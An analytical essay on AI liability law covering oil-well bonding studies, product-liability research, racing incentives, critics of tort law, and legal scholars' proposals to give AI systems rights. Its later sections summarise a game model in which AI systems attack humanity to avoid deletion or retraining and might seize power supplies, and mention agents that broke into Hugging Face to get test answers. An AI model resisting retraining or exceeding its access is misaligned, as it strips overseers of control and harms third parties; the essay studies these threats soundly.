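The damage fell too. Departing producers afterwards abandoned about 3 unsealed wells a month, down from about 16, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers accounted for the change, while large ones showed no meaningful shift. Judgment-proof theory predicts this pattern, because large producers could already pay for the harm they did. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69%, but Boomhower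 had only statewide totals and could not compare bonded with unbonded producers, so something else may explain part of that drop.

The study is good evidence that limited assets make firms careless and that compulsory cover can correct this. The richest AI developers, like the large producers, could pay for a $100 million accident, so an insurance rule would probably change little for accidents of that size. None of them could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, which puts them all in the position of the small producers. But companies selling bonds in Texas could look up a producer's safety record and had a fair idea of what sealing a well costs, while insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Texas also got safer partly because the worst producers left and better ones took over their wells. If an insurance rule drove out one of the handful of frontier developers, those remaining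 might be no more careful than the one that left.

### Toxic spills and the shift to small firms

The evidence on strict liability is weaker. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up the most contaminated sites, and most states have passed their own versions for other sites. Twenty-seven states had made polluters strictly liable under these laws by 1987, and 40 had by 1995. The rest required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared the number of people injured by chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995.

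Alberini and Austin found that strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half, once they allowed for the fact that states with a bad history of spills were more likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, states with strict liability had over twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states. When they looked only at states that already had strict liability, they found a much slower improvement, of roughly 10% over five years. An estimate that changes sign with the statistical method deserves some caution, although Alberini and Austin still concluded in the version published in 2002 that strict liability makes spills rarer and less severe.

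They also found that in strict-liability states, 1% more small manufacturing plants went with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants instead. One explanation is that strict liability pushed dangerous work toward firms too poor to pay for accidents. The published version is more cautious, suggesting that small firms may have specialised in riskier work without necessarily growing in number.

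Alberini and Austin retell the well-known case of the pesticide Kepone. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of it to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes from it sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32.

Newer evidence from oil fits this pattern. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells tended to pass to smaller companies. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later, and the gap was wider when the buyer was small. Escaping liability is only part of the explanation, since small operators also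 have lower costs and can keep an old well running for longer.

A frontier developer would struggle to copy Allied Chemical by handing model training, its most expensive work, to a company worth $32, because such a company couldn't afford it. But the developer could leave the riskiest uses of the model, such as letting agents trade or hack with little supervision, to start-ups that buy access and have almost no assets to lose. Victims could still sue the developer, though it could argue more convincingly that someone else caused the harm. Joint and several liability would weaken the incentive to hand over such work.

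### Research spending and new products

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability's effect on research and development at American manufacturers depended on how much it cost them. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research and development spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. At very high levels it reduced such spending, which fits the common complaint that liability makes companies afraid to invent things. The risk of lawsuits gives a company a reason to develop safer products, but if liability costs too much, the company may give up on the product. The study compared large firms in the 1980s with one another rather than following a change in the law, so inventive firms may simply have attracted more lawsuits.

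Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case in which liability reduced innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. Suppliers of plastics and silicone concluded that selling to implant makers wasn't worth the risk, and many stopped. Patents for medical implants then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants. DuPont's own research on plastics did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

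In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for medical implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting recovered gradually over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss from devices that were never developed was at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the harm from any injuries those devices might have caused.

They name AI as a field where this could happen again, and the parallel is close. A frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, many of them small enough to go bankrupt after one bad accident. If a hospital start-up's bankruptcy would leave the developer liable for the harm, the developer may stop selling to hospitals. That would do little to slow frontier research, just as DuPont kept inventing plastics, but patients would lose useful tools. A rule limited to catastrophes would discourage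 fewer of these sales, because most hospital software can't cause a catastrophe.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, later examined lawsuits against the device makers, following 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of that type to regulators in a given year. Rivals selling the same type of device slowed about half as much. The effect did not spread to other types of device and disappeared after the lawsuits ended. But the average case took about seven years, which in AI would cover many generations of models.

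Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits seemed safer, since a smaller share of the problem reports about them involved deaths or injuries. Galasso and Luo had no figures for how often doctors used each device, so they could not measure the injury rate. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. Lawyers' advice may also have caused part of the delay, because a company that redesigns a product during a lawsuit risks giving the claimant evidence that the old design was defective. An AI developer being sued might hesitate to patch a model for the same reason, which would be dangerous if the flaw could cause greater harm.

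Their data also show how much lawsuits depend on public information. For about 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of device failures in an unpublished database. Firms were less likely to face lawsuits over problems recorded there. If AI works the same way, laws that require developers to publish incidents will also make liability more effective and give developers more reason to dispute what counts as an incident.

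None of these studies involves a harm larger than any the industry had caused before. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* lists drugs, medical devices, private aircraft, cars and cigarettes as prominent targets of product lawsuits. Their makers can learn from past claims how much a mistake costs. The studies therefore support using liability for ordinary AI accidents, but for catastrophes they support only the narrower claim that firms respond to liability costs they can foresee and would have to pay.

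### Racing for a very large prize

AI developers also differ from oil drillers in how much they could win. Suppose a developer can pay for the $10 billion disaster in full. The $50 million safeguard saves it $60 million in expected damages, so buying it gains the developer $10 million. Now suppose installing the safeguard also delays the release, and the first company to release wins a market worth *V*. If the delay lowers the developer's chance of winning by *d*, it buys the safeguard only if

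*$10 million > d × V*

| Value of winning | Largest drop in the chance of winning that the developer will accept |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | 0.1 points |
| $100 billion | 0.01 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.001 points |

With $100 billion at stake, losing one percentage point costs the developer $1 billion. Damages of $10 billion are too small to outweigh that loss. They would have to be about $175 billion for the safeguard to be worth its price and the delay.

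Making every developer liable does not remove the problem. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of winning the $100 billion prize, and a developer that skips the safeguard gains one percentage point if its rival buys it. Skipping raises each developer's expected winnings by $1 billion whatever its rival does, so both skip. Their chances stay at 50%, and each bears $100 million in expected damages instead of the $90 million that the safeguard and the remaining risk would have cost. Both would prefer a law that required them both to buy the safeguard.

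A large prize can also make a developer more careful, because the developer has more to lose. If the disaster would put it out of the race, the safeguard protects a 50% chance of $100 billion. That chance is worth $50 billion, and 0.6% of it is $300 million. The developer would then accept a drop of about 0.3 points in its chance of winning, some thirty times as much as before. Still, most of that caution comes from fear of losing customers or being shut down, and would exist without any lawsuit.

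In the AXRP interview, Weil gave a more extreme example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. On the earlier figures, that risk has an expected cost to humanity of $80 billion, which exceeds the company's expected gain of $50 billion. If its owners have $300 billion at stake, their own expected loss is $300,000. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that many people think the danger from AI is above 10%, though he accepted that this might not apply to any one system. Even at 10%, the owners' expected loss would be $30 billion, still less than the expected gain, so they would stop only if they also valued their own lives or other people's.

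### Developers who don't believe in the risk

Filan also asked how to tell whether developers take risks because other people would bear the harm or because the developers misjudge the risks. Liability mainly addresses the first problem. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible expects to pay nothing for one, however large the damages would be. Weil accepted this in the interview and gave the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not take the risk of extinction seriously.

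Such a developer may still believe that small accidents can happen, so how courts respond to them can influence it. In the earlier near-miss example, a release has a 10% chance of an accident for which a jury would add $800 million in punitive damages. A developer that is sure the jury will reason this way expects to pay $80 million in punitive damages, even if it considers the jury's reasoning about catastrophe nonsense. It expects to pay $20 million if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the jury will reason this way, and nothing extra if it expects jurors to share its own opinion. Its lawyers' advice therefore matters more here than its scientists' views, and under current limits on punitive damages the lawyers could reasonably tell it not to worry.

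The essayist Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, doubts that managers make such calculations at all, because the costs of the worst disasters are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them. Insurers have to price the risk, so Weil relies on compulsory insurance to correct for developers who underestimate it.

Courts and insurers cannot help if everyone makes the same mistake. Weil accepts that this would be true of a system that looks safe on all the available evidence and then kills everyone.

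### Lawsuits and AI companies so far

Some AI companies have changed their products after being sued. In October 2025, a year after the mother in the *Garcia* case filed her claim, Character.AI said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after parents sued it over their 16-year-old son's suicide. The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced these decisions. But regulators, politicians and journalists were also pressing both companies, and OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure parents.

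OpenAI also adopted stricter rules for stopping dangerous tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although Hugging Face had decided not to sue. OpenAI may have feared other lawsuits, new laws, or another embarrassing accident. These cases are much weaker evidence than the Texas study, in which Boomhower could compare producers that had to buy a bond with those that did not yet have to. A frontier developer usually offers the same model across the country, so researchers can't easily compare its conduct in states with different liability rules.

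The chatbot cases also concern harm to a company's own users, who can take their business elsewhere. It is harder to determine whether liability protects people who don't use the company's products.

### Dean Ball's case against tort law

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes America's earlier attempt to make companies safer through liability, which Ball thinks failed. Until the middle of the twentieth century, contracts mostly determined who paid when a product caused harm. Then a group of judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi, expanded tort law to give manufacturers a reason to compete on safety. Ball sees the same hopes in today's arguments about AI.

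He blames the change for malpractice premiums that rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers leaving the American market, and towns removing diving boards from their swimming pools, among other losses. He says injured people gained little in return, because a few win huge sums and most get nothing. He calls this a "casino", a term he takes from the writer Peter Huber.

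Ball's opening example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer, but a jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million. Ball finds it absurd that a jury can overrule the experts. The experts were less united than he suggests, since the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classed the chemical as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Still, experts would disagree far more in a case where a jury had to decide whether an AI model could have caused a pandemic.

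Software makers have mostly avoided liability because they disclaim it in their terms of service and because lawyers have struggled to say what a careful programmer would have done. Ball credits this with much of the industry's growth, and points out that rocket launches and COVID vaccines were also protected from lawsuits. He doubts the protection will last for AI. Courts have already allowed a claim to proceed against Snap over a feature that displayed how fast its users were driving.

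He would prefer contracts negotiated between an AI system acting for the developer and one acting for each business customer. A hospital would get stricter terms than a florist. The contract could include compensation for third parties, and in return developers would be immune from tort claims. He also suggests protecting companies that meet industry standards or accept a regulator.

In the comments on Hyperdimensional, one reader replied to Ball that a bystander has no contract with the developer, so if tort law does not make a careless developer pay, the bystander bears a loss that the developer could have prevented more easily. Ball answered that contracts can deal with some harm to third parties and that people worried about AI safety talk about little else. A contract can promise money to strangers, but the two companies writing it have no reason to promise much unless the law would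 otherwise make them pay.

The same reader agreed that lawsuits cost too much but thought this hurts victims more than developers, who can afford lawyers. He wanted cheaper courts. He also objected to letting companies write the standards that excuse them.

Ball then questioned whether tort law makes companies careful at all, saying that a wide body of research casts "quite serious doubt" on it. The studies above don't support so broad a claim. Small oil producers plainly responded when they had to cover their damage, and device makers seem to have made safer products after being sued. The two men were closer on catastrophes. The reader was also somewhat sceptical that negligence law could control them, and Ball accepts that his contracts could not. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards written for catastrophic risk.

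### Other free-market critics

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to governing AI through lawsuits for similar reasons. It reports that the cost of the American tort system grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022. It would rather rely on competition and informed consumers, but competition protects third parties much less than it protects customers. The growth in costs is a reasonable concern for ordinary claims, which could number in the thousands, but it matters less for a catastrophe, which would produce one enormous case.

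In 2024 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a summary of the medical device research by the economists Galasso and Luo. Their results, at least for medical devices, mostly count against what they describe as a common belief in policy circles, that American product liability is onerous and discourages innovation. The summary doesn't commit the institute to a view on AI liability, but the findings weaken the case for opposing lawsuits mainly because they discourage invention.

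Liability may threaten new companies more than established ones. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh worries that the richest AI companies could cover their own losses while upstart competitors could not. The Texas results support his concern, since the smallest producers left in large numbers and the largest were hardly affected. Whether such exits are a loss depends on which firms leave. In Texas it was often those with the worst records, but in AI it might be a careful start-up that can't find an insurer. Volokh also gives the usual reply that other industries raised the same fears about innovation and courts generally let people sue them anyway.

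### Open models and foreign competitors

Developers that publish their models' weights are in much the same position as DuPont. They supply something useful to companies they don't control, and if one of those companies causes harm and goes bankrupt, the victims will look for someone richer to sue. A developer that gives its model away earns little from each user and would lose very little by stopping, so even a modest expected liability could persuade it to stop. Researchers and small businesses would then lose the model.

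Congress rescued the implant industry by exempting its suppliers from liability. Exempting the developers of open models would be riskier. DuPont sold an ordinary plastic, and the implant makers could test whether it was safe inside a jaw. Only the developer of an open model can test it before everyone has it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. An exemption would remove the developer's reason to run those tests. A narrower exemption might cover only developers that had tested for specified catastrophic abilities and found none.

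Attacks that use open models are hard to trace, so liability won't discourage every developer from publishing models openly. It may discourage the developers that are easiest to hold responsible, such as rich companies that expect claimants to find them, while developers that expect to stay hidden keep publishing.

Foreign developers are even harder to hold liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which argues for strict liability, acknowledges warnings that restraining AI research would weaken the United States against China. The implant case partly supports this worry. Foreign implant makers could buy from foreign suppliers, and American patenting fell significantly even compared with theirs.

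The size of the handicap depends on how much liability costs the developer. In the running example, a strictly liable developer that buys the safeguard pays $90 million per release for the safeguard and expected damages combined. That is less than 0.1% of a $100 billion prize and is unlikely to decide a race with China. Critics can't easily argue both that such damages are too small to make developers careful and that they are large enough to make them lose the race. A six-month delay, or a requirement to carry insurance that no insurer will sell, could seriously weaken an American developer's position, but these measures are also the most likely to change its behavior.

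## The economic method and the Center for Law and AI Risk

If liability makes developers careful, it is because they don't want to lose money. Some legal scholars want to apply the same reasoning to AI systems by letting them own property that a court could take away. One is Peter Salib, who helps run the Center for Law and AI Risk. *Peter Salib*, a profile from Forethought, a research organization where he is a visiting scholar, describes his interest as "law as an alignment technology". He thinks the law could give AI systems reasons to behave well, as it already does for powerful corporations whose goals differ from everyone else's.

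### The center and its agenda

In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco to discuss what the law could do about large-scale risks from AI. Eight legal scholars published the resulting research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024), the following March. It also introduced the newly formed Center for Law and AI Risk, which would give scholars a place to discuss draft papers and exchange ideas. The center's executive co-directors are Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama.

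The agenda treats alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, as a version of the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a chief executive, who has different aims and whose work is hard to monitor. Lawyers have long used contracts, audits, duties of loyalty and the threat of damages to control this problem. The comparison is useful, but an AI system today owns nothing, whereas a chief executive has a salary and a reputation to lose.

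The agenda lists 64 questions, on subjects from tax to the law of war. One is whether an agreement to pause AI development would break antitrust law, and another is how limited liability affects the deployment of dangerous systems. Others are whether AI agents should be able to make contracts, and whether some of them should be liable themselves, as corporations are.

The eight scholars have proposed different policies. Chinmayi Sharma would license AI engineers and hold them to malpractice standards, as the law does with doctors. Noam Kolt favors early regulation. Salib would give some AI systems legal rights.

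The center is separate from the Institute for Law and AI, which published Weil's article on judgment-proofness, but some people are affiliated with both. The Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil* lists Weil as a non-resident senior fellow at the institute, and the institute's own *Prof Peter N. Salib* lists Salib as a visiting senior fellow. The center's acronym, CLAIR, is also used by the Center for Law, AI & Robotics at the University of Southern Denmark, which studies how automation affects law and legal education.

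### Why both sides would attack

Salib wrote his most ambitious paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They ask why an AI system would attack humanity and whether the law could give it a reason not to. They consider systems that have goals in conflict with people's and can predict how people will react. These systems are moderately powerful, meaning they might win a conflict with humanity but would run a real risk by starting one.

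The paper models this as a two-player game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so humans attack an AI system if they delete it or retrain it to pursue different goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

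Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AIs do, and the same is true for the AIs. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

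Salib and Goldstein think current law helps create the dilemma. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete it, and the police and courts will back the owner. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The first system can't pursue its goals once it is replaced, so it does better by acting first.

Threatening the system with damages or punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything. In that respect it is like a judgment-proof firm.

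Salib and Goldstein show that whether a right not to be deleted would keep the peace between humans and AIs depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that under this right, AIs got 1,500 when they obeyed humans who exploited their work, and humans got 3,500. AIs would then do better by obeying than by attacking, which would bring them 1,000, and humans would do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone, which would bring 3,000. But if a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AIs. That would leave humans with less than 2,999, so they would do better by leaving the AIs alone. The right also brings humans only a loss, so an AI system would have reason to expect them to repeal it.

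### How trade could bring peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue when someone injures them. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and use that time for its own goals. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, but they couldn't enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to attack each other, because no court would be left after a successful attack.

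In the model, each bargain is worth 3 units to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack, so peaceful trade is the best outcome for both.

War remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. The paper argues that both sides will still choose trade when it is worth far more than war. It also suggests granting the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate.

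The required level of trust depends heavily on how valuable trade is. Let *T* be the value of trade to each side and *q* the chance that the other side attacks. In the simple version of the game, where a side that trades gets nothing if the other attacks, trading is better if

*(1 − q)T > 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q)*

| Number of bargains | Value of trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of an attack is below |
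|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,700 | 5,100 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

At 1,667 bargains, the slightest suspicion would lead either side to attack. By 3,000 bargains, peace could survive a good deal of distrust.

The model also leaves out discounting, which means valuing a gain less the longer one has to wait for it. Salib and Goldstein say that adding it would generally just increase the number of bargains required. That is true only if the discount is small. If each bargain is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even endless trade is worth no more than *3/d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With a bargain every day, the limit is a discount of about 20% a year, which most people and companies could stay under. With one bargain a year, both sides would need almost perfect patience. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements,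 so the problem may be small, but more bargains can't solve it for an AI system that cares only about the near future.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. The paper cites research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to AIs, which, unlike human traders, might be able to copy themselves or outgrow the need for a trading partner.

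### Which AI would pay?

A court can't take money from an AI system unless it can identify which system caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Several companies' systems contributed to the plan, the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the system that approved the connection.

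The paper distinguishes two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects an AI system's actions to a human or company. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could not make this connection because it could not tell whose agents had broken in. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

Many scholars think thin identity is enough. Jack Balkin, for instance, argues that the law should decide how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Making Walmart pay may lead it to choose and supervise its staff more carefully, but it can't watch everyone all the time. The employee can prevent the murders by not committing them, so the law also threatens him with punishment.

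Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, which its AI manager could share in limited ways with other systems. Every action under the certificate would be traceable to a human owner, who could be liable for harm he could reasonably have prevented.

Thick identity would develop more gradually. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its manager would therefore share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any other system might waste the money or commit a wrong that the A-corp had to pay for. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close. The survivors would behave more like single agents and take care to avoid damages.

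This could work for frequent, moderate harms, where an A-corp could lose money many times before it closed. It would work less well for catastrophes, because a badly run A-corp might cause one before losses forced it to close. An A-corp with few assets would also be judgment-proof, so lawmakers might have to require it to hold insurance.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki goes further and would ban companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would make crime harder, because each would have a known owner and something to lose. That is plausible only for AI systems inside A-corps, since someone planning a crime would prefer an agent with no certificate. The law would therefore also have to stop banks, cloud companies and other businesses from dealing with uncertified agents.

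### Will AIs respond as companies do?

Companies respond to damages because owners and managers want money. Nobody can yet choose or observe an AI system's goals with the same confidence. Arbel and colleagues answer that a court needn't know an AI system's goals to deter it, since losing computing power would set back almost any long-term goal. They add that the argument applies to AI systems that pursue goals competently, whether or not they are conscious.

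The answer is weaker for agents with short-term goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. Such an agent has no use for money after the test, so the prospect of losing it would not make the agent more careful. It also has little reason to overthrow humanity, the danger that *AI Rights for Human Safety* addresses, but it could do a lot of damage while trying to get the answers. The law would have to rely on the developer to prevent that damage.

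AI systems with long-term goals might stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein address this possibility with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in work. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires Betty. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers while it did something more valuable.

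Whether the system would do so depends on which resource it is short of. If it lacks chips, it can save them by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, people compete with it for that energy, and the paper concedes that the system would then do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The expected losses from a war can preserve peace for a while, even without trade. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side expects to get 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. People could keep the expected losses high by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI system attacked. Losing that production would hurt the system far more than it hurt people, but the system would also have a strong reason to disable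 the preparations first.

Neither reason for peace would restrain an AI system that could win easily and had no use for human work. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving such a system rights would make no difference, because "we are dead either way".

### Could rights make AI more dangerous?

A moderately powerful AI system could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable, until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, war is practically certain without rights, so granting them would at worst delay it. They admit that a delayed war could be much more destructive.

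That reply depends on treating the world without rights as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper mentions other games that might describe that world, and says it uses the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to solve. But if humans and AIs could already live in peace without these rights, giving a dangerous system money might cause a war. The paper assumes its payoffs rather than measuring them, so the model can show how rights might help but not how likely they are to help.

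The two scholars would limit the danger by giving AI systems duties as well as rights. The law could forbid the systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use computing power. The scholars would also withhold rights to privacy, copying and self-improvement. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system become impossible to control, even if no harm had yet occurred. This resembles Weil's punitive damages for near misses, and courts would have similar trouble estimating a danger that had not yet appeared.

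### Pricing a risk nobody can measure

The following objections apply to anyone who uses the economic method, including Shavell, Weil and Trout, and not just to the center. One is that nobody knows the numbers the method depends on. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 trillion. An expert who thinks its probability is 1 in 100,000 would put the expected cost at $1 billion, while one who thinks it is 1 in 100 would put it at $1 trillion.

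The best answer is that if nobody chooses a number, the developer pays nothing for the risk, which is too little by either expert's estimate. The experts can also agree on cheap precautions.

If a precaution would halve the risk, the optimist and the pessimist disagree about it only if it costs between $500 million and $500 billion. Suppose a delay would halve the risk and cost $10 billion. A regulator who gave the pessimist's estimate a 1% weight and the optimist's 99% would put the expected cost of the disaster at about $11 billion. The delay would then be worth $5.5 billion, and the regulator would reject it. At a 2% weight, the delay would be worth $10.5 billion, and the regulator would require it. The decision depends on whether the pessimist deserves 1% or 2% of the regulator's confidence, which economics cannot settle.

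### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The problem gets worse if the regulator keeps adding more extreme possibilities. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that the expected loss may then have no finite value.

Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer someone is. In one common version, the loss of wellbeing roughly doubles each time people's consumption halves. If each further halving is at least half as likely as the one before, it adds at least as much to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit.

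The probabilities of extreme outcomes can fall this slowly when people have little data. Weitzman's example was how much the planet warms as carbon dioxide accumulates. Scientists estimate both the likely warming and the range of uncertainty around it from limited evidence, which makes very high values more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call this a fat-tailed distribution. To get a finite answer, an economist has to set a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, and the answer then depends largely on that limit.

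William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities of extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough, and the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid an infinitesimal chance of ruin, such as from an asteroid, and people don't behave that way. He also argued that people can learn as the climate changes and correct their policies before the worst happens.

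His objection to unlimited losses applies equally to AI. People accept small risks of death every day, so even extinction can have a finite cost in these calculations. But the choice of limit matters enormously, as Weitzman argued. The earlier figure of $80 quadrillion counts only people alive today, and a legislature that counted ten times as many people would get a figure ten times as large.

Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring for AI, because warming takes decades, while an AI catastrophe might come without smaller accidents to learn from first. In that case, the first price put on AI risk would have to be roughly right.

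The theorem makes little difference to ordinary damages, because a developer can't lose more than it has. It matters most for Trout's fee on training runs and Weil's punitive damages, which are meant to charge for the whole expected loss. If that loss had no finite value, either policy would amount to a ban.

### What victims are owed

Some philosophers of law reject the idea that tort law exists to set prices. They defend corrective justice, the view that someone who wrongs another person has a duty to repair that wrong. Ernest Weinrib defends one version in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), and Jules Coleman another in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). They point out that deterrence doesn't explain why damages should go to the victim rather than the state.

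*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows why putting a price on deaths troubles many people. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger. The jury heard evidence that Ford knew how to make the fuel tank safer at modest cost but had delayed the change to save money. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

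On the economic view, a careful company should compare the cost of a safer fuel tank with the harm it would prevent, so Ford's mistake would have been miscalculating. Many jurors object to the comparison itself. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had analyzed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before deciding against it. Fear of the same reaction could stop an AI developer from estimating how many people its model might kill.

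Economists answer that a figure such as Weil's $10 million per life means that people will typically give up about $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. It is not a fee for killing someone. Using the figure makes a company spend more on safety than it would if it ignored deaths. Prevention would also have helped the dead more than damages, which can't repair a death.

Corrective justice is of little use against catastrophes, because the duty to repair a wrong arises only after someone has suffered it, when the developer may be unable to pay. It is more persuasive as an objection to awarding one injured company $800 million for a danger to everyone else. A civil penalty paid to the state for the wider risk would be consistent with both corrective justice and the economic approach, because the developer would still pay for that risk and the injured company would collect only for its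 own loss.

### Harm that AI does now

Critics of work on catastrophic risk also worry that it distracts from the people AI already harms. *Nature* argued this in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The 2024 agenda partly supports this criticism. It defines AI safety to include short-term risks and mentions manipulation and mass surveillance, but none of its 64 questions is about discrimination in hiring, lending or policing.

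Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about legislators and law professors, whose time for AI is limited.

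Some legal changes would help with both kinds of harm. If AI agents carried reliable identification, a person who lost her savings to one could find out whom to sue, and so could a company like Hugging Face. Other changes would help with only one kind. A rule that applies only to disasters costing more than $1 billion would not help parents whose child was encouraged by a chatbot to kill himself, and a rule written for their case may not cover a model that a developer has never released.
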